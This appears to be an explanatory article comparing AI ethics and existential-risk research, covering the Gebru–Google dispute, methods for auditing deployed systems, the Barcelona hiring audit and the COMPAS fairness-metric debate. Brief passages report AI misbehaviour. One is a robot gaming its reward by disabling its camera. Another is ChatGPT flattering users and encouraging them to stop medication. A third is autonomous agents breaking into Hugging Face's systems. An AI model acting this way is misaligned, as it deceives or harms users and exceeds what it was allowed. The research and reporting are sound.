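# AI ethics researchers and harms from deployed systems, compared with existential-risk research

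## Who are AI ethics researchers and existential-risk researchers?

AI ethics researchers study how artificial intelligence affects people now, especially in fairness, accountability, privacy, labour and abuse. Existential-risk researchers study how AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and how to prevent that. Most researchers in both groups think companies are building AI with too little restraint, but the two groups disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which dangers deserve attention, money and laws.

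Ethics researchers mostly study AI systems already in use, such as software that scores loan applicants or advises judges on whom to release before trial. They look for harm that has already happened and that others can check from records, measurements or court findings. For example, a 2020 draft paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors used a 2017 case in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's post, "good morning" in Arabic, into Hebrew as "attack them", and he was then arrested, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Nobody can produce a similar record for human extinction, so existential-risk researchers work from theory, forecasts and experiments on AI models. Much of the dispute between the two groups is about how much weight to give that evidence.

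Both fields use the word "alignment" for making an AI system's behaviour fit what people intend or value, but they disagree about whose values count. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes this split. Safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property that tests can verify, and they tend to blame failures on a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers look at the institutions around the system and ask whose interests the objective represented. If a hiring tool ranks applicants exactly as the employer wishes, an engineer could fairly call it aligned, but an ethics researcher would ask what was at stake for the applicants, whom nobody consulted.

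"AI safety" is a more ambiguous term. It can mean only existential-risk research, or any work on stopping AI systems from doing damage, including work on models that fail when conditions change or that an attacker can manipulate (robustness). Roytburg and Miller, like many people, use the term for both robustness and existential risk. A count of "AI safety" papers can therefore include papers that aren't about extinction, and someone who works on safety may have no settled view about extinction.

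### Discrimination, civil rights and the fairness conferences

People worried about who gains and who loses from automation before modern machine learning existed. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other, took up the question decades ago. The political theorist Langdon Winner was writing about the politics of machines in 1980. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by its origin. Some bias comes from social institutions that existed before the system, some from technical constraints, and some appears only once people use the system in a particular setting.

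Civil rights organisations became involved later. In February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of "big data", a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP released a set of civil rights principles for companies and government. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), this was the first time national civil rights groups had spoken publicly about what big data meant for communities of colour and women. Data & Society's *Data & Civil Rights* (2014) records that some of the same people met researchers, officials and companies that October at a Washington conference on criminal justice, education, employment, finance, health and housing.

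In the same year, computer scientists started their own workshop, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. Moritz Hardt, one of its founders, told the journalist Tom Simonite that "people thought it was silly to work on this." Simonite reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) that by 2016 the workshop filled a hall at New York University's law school, with staff from the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission in the audience. The talks were still rather mathematical. Speakers argued over definitions of fairness that could be written as code, and said less about racism or economic pressure.

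The workshop grew into a full conference in February 2018. According to the conference, which has been called ACM FAccT since 2020, its organisers expected more than 450 people from computing, statistics, social science and law, and paid for it partly with grants from Google and Facebook. The two papers that won prizes that year illustrate the range of topics. One was a mathematical analysis of how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair, and the other was a case study of the risk scores that child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used when screening calls about maltreatment. A second conference, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also first met in February 2018.

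Several small institutes formed alongside the conferences. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, while a graduate student at MIT, after noticing that face-detection software worked less well on Black people. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social consequences of AI. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, after leaving Google.

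### Superintelligence and the technical safety agenda

Existential-risk research began with philosophical argument. Roytburg and Miller trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if people built a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Bostrom held that the outcome could be extremely good or catastrophic, and that alignment research therefore had to be done before anyone built one. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape control and kill everyone. He co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Much of the early money and many of the recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to wherever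 they do the most good. Many people in the movement give preventing extinction a very high priority.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, marked the turn to engineering. It set out five problems, using a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects). It might switch off its own camera to avoid seeing any mess (reward hacking). Its owner cannot inspect every job it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should not push a wet mop into a socket while trying out new methods (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). These problems can arise without superintelligence, which is one reason the wide sense of "AI safety" took hold. But the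 older fears carried over. Roytburg and Miller connect the side-effects problem to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a machine smarter than its supervisors.

That agenda led to work on alignment itself, on control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm) and on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Most of the people who do this work are now at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, non-profit groups such as Redwood Research and METR, or government bodies, of which the UK AI Security Institute is the best known. They have no equivalent of FAccT. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) drew its ethics papers from the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES,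 1,775 papers in all, but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety. For safety, it therefore extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because new work often appears first as a preprint or a blog post.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Ethics research also depended on companies, and in December 2020 that dependence led to a public fight. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's small Ethical AI team. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict words. Bender had not, so the two wrote a paper with Mitchell, three other Google researchers and one of Bender's students.

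*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, reported no new experiments. In the published version, they argued that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, and that the climate damage falls hardest on people who are least likely to benefit from the models. They wrote that text scraped from the internet over-represents dominant viewpoints and that there is too much of it for anyone to document. They also thought that the race for size drew effort away from other kinds of research, and that readers would find meaning in fluent text where there was none, which is why the title refers to parrots. An academic who saw the submitted draft told Simonite that it was "middle of the road".

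In November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. According to Gebru's email to colleagues, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. She said those staff only asked for updates for two months, and then she was given about a week to comply with the order. Her manager could read criticisms of the paper aloud to her from a confidential document without saying who had written them. Gebru replied to Kacholia that she would remove her own name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she would leave once she had time to settle her team. She also wrote in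 the email to colleagues that Google was silencing marginalised people, and that colleagues should stop writing diversity documents because nothing came of them. In a radio interview for WVTF (2020), she said that the paper was not really the point, after years of having to fight for everything at the company.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He also said the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google identify everyone managers had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. In a message to Gebru, Kacholia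 gave a further reason for ending her employment at once, saying that parts of Gebru's email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google's account is stronger on the timing than on the substance. Vice also reported that the paper went for internal review on 7 October and was approved a day later. Still, someone at Google did approve it, and Gebru's colleagues answered the two-week rule with data on how earlier reviews had gone. The complaint about missing research is weak. The draft cited 128 works, including some on smaller models and on measuring bias, and a gap in the citations normally leads to a revision. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Whether Gebru resigned or Google fired her depends on whether a conditional offer to leave later counts as a resignation, though Google chose the date she left.

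It is still not known who wanted the paper stopped or why. Some of Simonite's sources suspected a commercial motive, because language models were becoming important to Google's search engine. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams at the company. One Google researcher thought Gebru's conduct towards colleagues was "very far outside the norm". Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) still describes the episode as a firing over the paper, a simpler account than the evidence supports.

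The damage to trust is easier to establish. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a protest by 15 December. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, accusing her of taking confidential documents. She had been using a script to collect her notes on alleged discrimination, and her lawyers said Google had punished her for raising concerns about race and gender. The paper was published with four names on it, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2021) later listed all seven authors in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had entered the field partly through Gebru, concluded that "the true accountability needs to come from the outside".

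### Who does the work, and who crosses the line

Company staff had already changed some products. Simonite describes how a member of the Ethical AI team stopped Gmail's suggested replies from defaulting to "he" for an engineer, and how the team helped persuade Google to restrict its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers. But such staff can be dismissed at will. Academics in computer science, law and sociology have more freedom to publish, though they have much less money and seldom have a large company's data or computing power.

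Non-profit groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League carry out audits, which are structured tests of a system, its data or the organisation using it against a stated standard. Journalists sometimes do this too. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, and found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. Its maker disputed the finding. Regulators also employ technical staff. Latanya Sweeney, who gave a keynote at the first FAccT conference, had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. People affected by these systems do part of the work as well, often without the title of researcher, when they notice that something is wrong, keep the letters they receive, and complain or sue.

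The two groups overlap, although the public disputes over the open letters of 2023 may suggest otherwise. *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among the sponsors of the first AIES. The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The next morning's programme had an hour on value alignment, followed by an hour on bias and fairness in the same room. Huw Price, a philosopher who had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was one of the programme chairs, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for warning about losing control of AI, sat on the programme committee.

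Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in the two fields rarely write papers together, but some researchers have built careers working in both. They include Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, and Russell, who helped found a professional body called the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

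## How do researchers find out that a system is harming people?

Researchers find harm by auditing a system or by collecting reports from the people it affects. An audit produces measurements that others can check, but someone has to suspect a particular system first, and the company behind it usually holds the data. Reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, though they rarely show how common a problem is.

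*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit fairly strictly. The auditor has to be separate from the team that built the system, examine a specific, named target, and compare it with stated expectations so that others can hold somebody responsible. This definition excludes papers that test a fairness formula on a model their authors trained for the purpose.

### The steps of an audit

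An auditor first chooses a system and a suspected harm. Reporters at ProPublica and The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology companies, often start from readers' tips, and lawyers start from their clients' complaints. The auditor also needs a standard to judge the system by, which can be as vague as a company's published principles or as exact as a numerical threshold.

An auditor's access to a system largely determines the method. An auditor who can only use the system from outside has to write test inputs. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) describes one such test. Wilson and Caliskan took identical CVs, changed only the names to suggest a different ethnicity or gender, and had a system rank them against a job description. A consistent change in rank therefore had to come from the name. An auditor with records of past decisions can instead measure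 what happened to real people, but people differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell what caused a gap between groups.

The auditor then compares groups, for example by how often the system selects their members or makes mistakes about them, and checks whether any gap could be due to chance, to more records missing for one group than for another, or to some innocent cause. Companies and rival academics will raise these possibilities if the auditor doesn't. When ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, the program's maker and outside academics attacked the statistics. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, blame such disputes largely on auditors' poor access to information. ProPublica's dataset may have lacked some of the information that COMPAS used.

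Finally, the auditor discloses the result to the company, a regulator, a court or the public. Some audits never reach this step. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch ended its investigation of Instagram's algorithms because of pressure from Meta.

### What different kinds of access can show

The most limited kind of access is black-box access, in which the auditor sends queries and sees only the answers. The auditor can show that a system treats two inputs differently, but not why it does so or how often such inputs come up in ordinary use.

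When a platform tailors its results to each user, auditors need more than queries. They can create fake accounts, known as sock puppets, with different profiles and compare what the platform shows them. Auditors control each account's history, but a fake account never behaves quite like a person. They can also collect a platform's public pages automatically, which is called scraping. Scraped pages show what the platform publishes but not who saw it, so The Markup asked Facebook users to donate data from their own accounts when it investigated discriminatory advertising.

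Government systems often have no public page to scrape, so auditors need records. ProPublica got the COMPAS data through a public records request. The researchers Koulish and Evans used court orders to get individual records from the program that US immigration authorities use to assess detainees' risk. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights saw only tables of totals for each group when it examined the tax authority's fraud detection for childcare benefits, but these were enough to serve as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net had neither records nor the working model for a welfare fraud system, so it rebuilt the model from what it knew of the design and tested the copy on invented profiles.

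Zaccour and colleagues tested how far an auditor can trust partial records. They trained a model on data about people released on parole in Georgia, measured its racial gap on the full audit data, and then degraded the data in various ways. When the model disadvantaged Black people by about seven percentage points, more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 records and a quarter of samples of 500 pointed to a disadvantage for white people instead. Losing one important variable could also mislead the auditor. Adding random noise to the totals to protect individuals' privacy did little damage unless the sample was small or the noise extreme. Privacy is therefore a fairly weak reason for refusing to release totals, at least for large systems.

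Researchers can get richer access by agreement with a company, but the company sets the terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 25 November 2026) gives this account and tries to measure what auditors gain from looking inside the model, making more queries and using more computing power.

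Researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them different levels of access to the model they were auditing. The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups in the model's average predictions. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor's network was reasonably large, while a view of the model's internal layers cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from enough outputs alone.

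In the second task, a hypothetical dishonest company answered the auditor's queries with the model's responses to other inputs. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. With full access to the internal layers, the average score rose to nearly 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The third task was to spot lies by large language models. Access to a single internal layer helped a great deal, but detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds.

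An auditor can therefore sometimes accept more queries instead of access to the model's internals, but only if they trust the company's answers. This is useful in negotiations, but the first two tasks used simulated classifiers with only five input variables, and Goyal and colleagues do not claim that the same trade-offs hold elsewhere. They also left out access to the organisation, such as its staff, procedures and logs. A recent audit in Barcelona suggests that this can matter as much as anything inside the model.

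### Barcelona Activa's hiring process

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers using TalentClue, a search platform from an outside vendor. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. She divided the process into seven stages and recorded what the agency could not see at each.

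| Stage | What happens | What the agency cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends a job description and pay range | Whether the requirements exclude people unfairly, since no set procedure exists for reviewing them |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes over the vacancy | How one analyst's decisions compare with another's |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the description into filters and search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
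| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks candidates | How the matching works, and whether the analyst filtered by sex or age |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns a list of profiles | Whom the search left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates by hand | Why the analyst passed anyone over |
| 7. Hiring | The employer interviews and decides | What happened to the people on the shortlist |

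Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An audit that looked only at this total would have passed the system, and Galdón-Clavell says the bias audits that New York City requires look only at such totals.

She then compared groups at each stage with the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by a reference group's. If analysts shortlist 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign. This threshold, known as the four-fifths benchmark, comes from guidelines US regulators issued in 1978. It does not settle whether anyone broke the law, and neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent number.

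For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men:

7.43 / 9.45 = 0.786

Women narrowly missed the benchmark, which would have required a rate of 7.56%. The overall figure hid a disadvantage in the better jobs. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs, but there was no such gap in jobs paying less than €15,000 or in part-time work, where women did slightly better than men.

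Other results are more striking but less certain. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but the dataset had only 285 entries for non-binary candidates. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appeared in the dataset. The agency may have failed to reach them or screened them out, or someone may have removed them before the auditors received the data.

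The audit can't show who or what caused the gaps. TalentClue's vendor did not disclose its matching logic to the agency or the auditors, and analysts' keywords could not be recovered from the platform because analysts never wrote them down. The data do not cover candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. Sex is missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges, in discussing the audit's limits, that applicants' characteristics may play a part. She therefore goes too far in arguing that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time work because analysts, not candidates, do the matching. Education may be one such characteristic. Analysts shortlisted people with higher qualifications about 40% less often than high school graduates, and women in the pool were more likely to have those qualifications.

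The reassuring figure for hiring is also uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers. The same person can appear in many entries, but the standard significance tests assume that entries are independent, so the results are probably less certain than the tests suggest.

The gap in shortlisting rates also shrank over time, from 6.5 percentage points in men's favor in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall rate halved, from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have shrunk the gap to a little over 3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved as well, though nobody has established why. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor such systems continuously. Her company, Eticas, sells audits, so it has an interest in that advice, but a single audit in either year would have given a misleading picture of the other.

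### Audits and paperwork inside companies

A company's own staff have access to the training data and to the people who made the decisions, and they can act before the product reaches anyone. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, set out a procedure for checking systems internally before release. Most of the group worked at Google. They illustrated the procedure with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

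The audit has five stages. In scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could hurt, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. In mapping, they list everyone involved, interview the engineers and start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a design could go wrong. The photo booth might not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where people aren't expected to smile in formal portraits. In artifact collection, they gather the project's documents and note which are missing. In testing, they try to make the system fail and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth might need more varied training data and a smile trigger that stays off until the customer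 turns it on, and the company might have to abandon the child abuse tool.

Both clients are fictional, so the paper shows how such an audit could work but doesn't show that it prevents harm. It also states the main weakness, which is that the auditors and the product team have the same employer. Gebru and Mitchell both stopped working at Google within 13 months of the paper's publication. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

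Two of the documents that auditors collect, datasheets and model cards, have become well known. Gebru and others proposed datasheets in 2018, modeling them on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why and how someone assembled a dataset, what it contains, whether it concerns people, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it, and its suitable uses. Mitchell and others proposed model cards in 2019. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses, how its developers tested it, how well it works for different groups of people, and its known limits.

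*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) calls model cards the primary way of documenting AI models, but found that developers write mostly about capability and reliability and neglect fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards covered in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% described the model's architecture, its computing needs and some evaluation metrics. About 60% mentioned uses the model was not meant for, and about 20% included anything on how to interpret its workings.

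That sample may make model cards look better than they usually are. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a much larger analysis by Liang and colleagues, who found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *Position: Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds that models often perform differently in independent use than their providers reported. A card can therefore help an auditor decide what to test, but it is poor evidence that a system is fair.

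Datasheets have probably fared worse, since Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documenting data as slow and optional. The EU's AI Act will require technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, but lawmakers have postponed these requirements until December 2027.

### Reports from the people affected

Incident databases collect cases that have already been reported. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the world's news and has catalogued more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a case, has more than 1,600 reports, according to Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. Researchers can use these databases to find precedents and see what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't calculate the rate of harm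 from them, because journalists cover only some cases and nobody knows how many people used each system without trouble.

Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for harms that never make the news. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI, or serious anxiety about it. The posts included complaints that experts' lists tend to miss or treat too broadly, such as particular kinds of privacy violation, and growing concerns such as employers bringing in AI tools too early and grief after a company withdrew an AI companion. The count is unreliable because, when the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 70% of the posts the model picked out belonged there, although a later sorting step should remove some of the errors. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American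 and better educated than the public.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) call for a more systematic approach in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience, and whoever ran the scheme would pool the reports, look for patterns and act on them. An incident database, by contrast, covers separate events involving any system. Pooling matters most for harms that a single person cannot recognise. For example, someone whose bank turns down their loan application cannot know whether it accepted others with the same finances.

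Their model is the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the pooled reports suggested that the extra risk was limited to younger men. No single report could have shown that pattern, and even an unusual number of reports is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cause.

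Public reporting happened informally with ChatGPT in April 2025. After OpenAI changed the model behind it, users posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change within about a week. Dai and colleagues attribute the quick reversal partly to luck, because the problem affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts. Reports of a fault that hurt only a few people might never have spread. They know of no public reporting scheme like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI. Whoever set one up would have to account for some groups reporting more readily than others, and decide who runs it. A company can fix its own product but may ignore the reports, while an outside body can only press the company to act.

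Researchers have also asked ordinary users to do the auditing. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i, who discussed how chatbots misrepresent Hawaiian culture. In one example from the paper, ChatGPT said that the islanders welcomed Captain Cook at first, that tensions grew and that he died there in 1779. The answer left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. An outside auditor checking the answer for false statements could easily have passed it.

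Users also miss problems. Rezk and colleagues had 21 people in Glasgow examine a search engine, first with an older keyword method and then with a more capable neural one. The participants raised concerns about fairness and missing context, which standard accuracy scores don't measure. But they trusted the neural version more and did not notice when the researchers secretly manipulated its rankings. The group was small and mostly students and university staff, but if the result holds more widely, audits by users will be least reliable for the most polished products.

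### Which audits led to accountability

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They looked for consequences such as fines, lawsuits and changes to products. Journalists had the greatest effect. Campaign groups also often got results, frequently through the courts. The UK's data protection regulator could impose penalties itself, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effect of academic audits was often unclear, though a few, such as the Gender Shades study of face analysis software, led companies to improve their products.

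Most consultants' audits left no visible trace. One exception was an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned it from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope. The company later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the auditors' findings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) takes up the review's warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without being so.

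The comparison between professions is rough. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined only two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, so their review shows that journalists' audits can have large effects but not that they typically do. Their academic sample left out general journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where high-profile audits may appear. Consultants often work confidentially, so the review may have missed some of their successes.

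An audit's success seemed to depend more on whether the auditor named a specific system and asked for a specific change than on whether they worked inside or outside the company, or before or after launch. Most academic auditors had concentrated on measurement. About a third of the abstracts for audits of products, models and algorithms mentioned bias, but only 14% mentioned accountability.

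## How is unfair treatment measured, and why do the measures conflict?

Researchers measure unfair treatment by comparing how often a system selects people from different groups, or how often it makes mistakes about them. The measures conflict because the outcome a system predicts is often more common in one group than in another. When it is, a system that makes mistakes generally can't be fair by every measure at once.

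The disparate impact ratio, which the Barcelona audit used, compares only selection rates, not whether the selected people turned out to be suitable. When a system predicts something that researchers can check later, such as a new arrest or an unpaid loan, they can also compare its mistakes across groups. The best-known argument about how to compare them concerned COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending.

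### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how its reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and kept those for people awaiting trial. COMPAS scores each person from 1 to 10. The reporters counted any score above 4, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending. They then searched court and jail records for a new arrest within two years. These were the results for Black defendants:

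| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, or 45%, by giving them a medium or high score. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. COMPAS missed 532 of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest, or 28%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Of the 2,174 Black defendants COMPAS flagged, 1,369 had a new arrest, or 63%.

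ProPublica calculated the same rates for 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica based its conclusion that COMPAS was biased on the first two rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a medium or high score. Among defendants who were arrested again, white people were much more likely than Black people to have a low score.

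The vendor, Northpointe (now called equivant), reanalysed the data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Northpointe relied on the third row. If 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffend, a judge can read a flag in about the same way whatever the defendant's race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who also criticised ProPublica, checked calibration, meaning whether people with the same score reoffend equally often in each group. COMPAS passed that test too, at least approximately.

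ProPublica had published the 63% and 59% itself, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which rows of the table mattered. Some critics also thought a cutoff of 4 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only "high" scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be false positives. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before the adjustment and 1.7 times as high after it.

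Barenstein (2019) made a more serious complaint in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reporting that the files ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years contained the wrong proportion of reoffenders. Any base rate or PPV calculated from those files would therefore be wrong. The two error rates are less affected, because researchers calculate one only among people who reoffended and the other only among people who didn't.

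COMPAS was less fair between the sexes than between races by the standard of its vendor, Northpointe. About 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women, so a high score meant a noticeably lower risk for a woman than for a man. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the error rates could not match

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' demands were incompatible. Call the share of a group that has the outcome *p*, the group's base rate. In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and the system correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people do not have it, and the system wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* of those. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must be (1 − PPV)/PPV. *N* cancels, which leaves:

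[FPR × (1 − p)] / [(1 − FNR) × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a system has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups. The last two factors are then the same for both, and multiply to (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.4. If half of Group A has the outcome, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.40. If a fifth of Group B has it, p/(1 − p) is 0.25 and the false positive rate is only 0.10. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

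| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Have the outcome, missed | 200 | 80 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not have it, not flagged | 300 | 720 |
| PPV | 300/500 = 0.60 | 120/200 = 0.60 |
| False negative rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 80/200 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 80/800 = 0.10 |

Both groups get two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Group A has more people to flag correctly, so it also gets more wrong flags, and it has fewer people who could be wrongly flagged.

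In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and the false negative rate had been equal for both groups, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the gap that ProPublica found.

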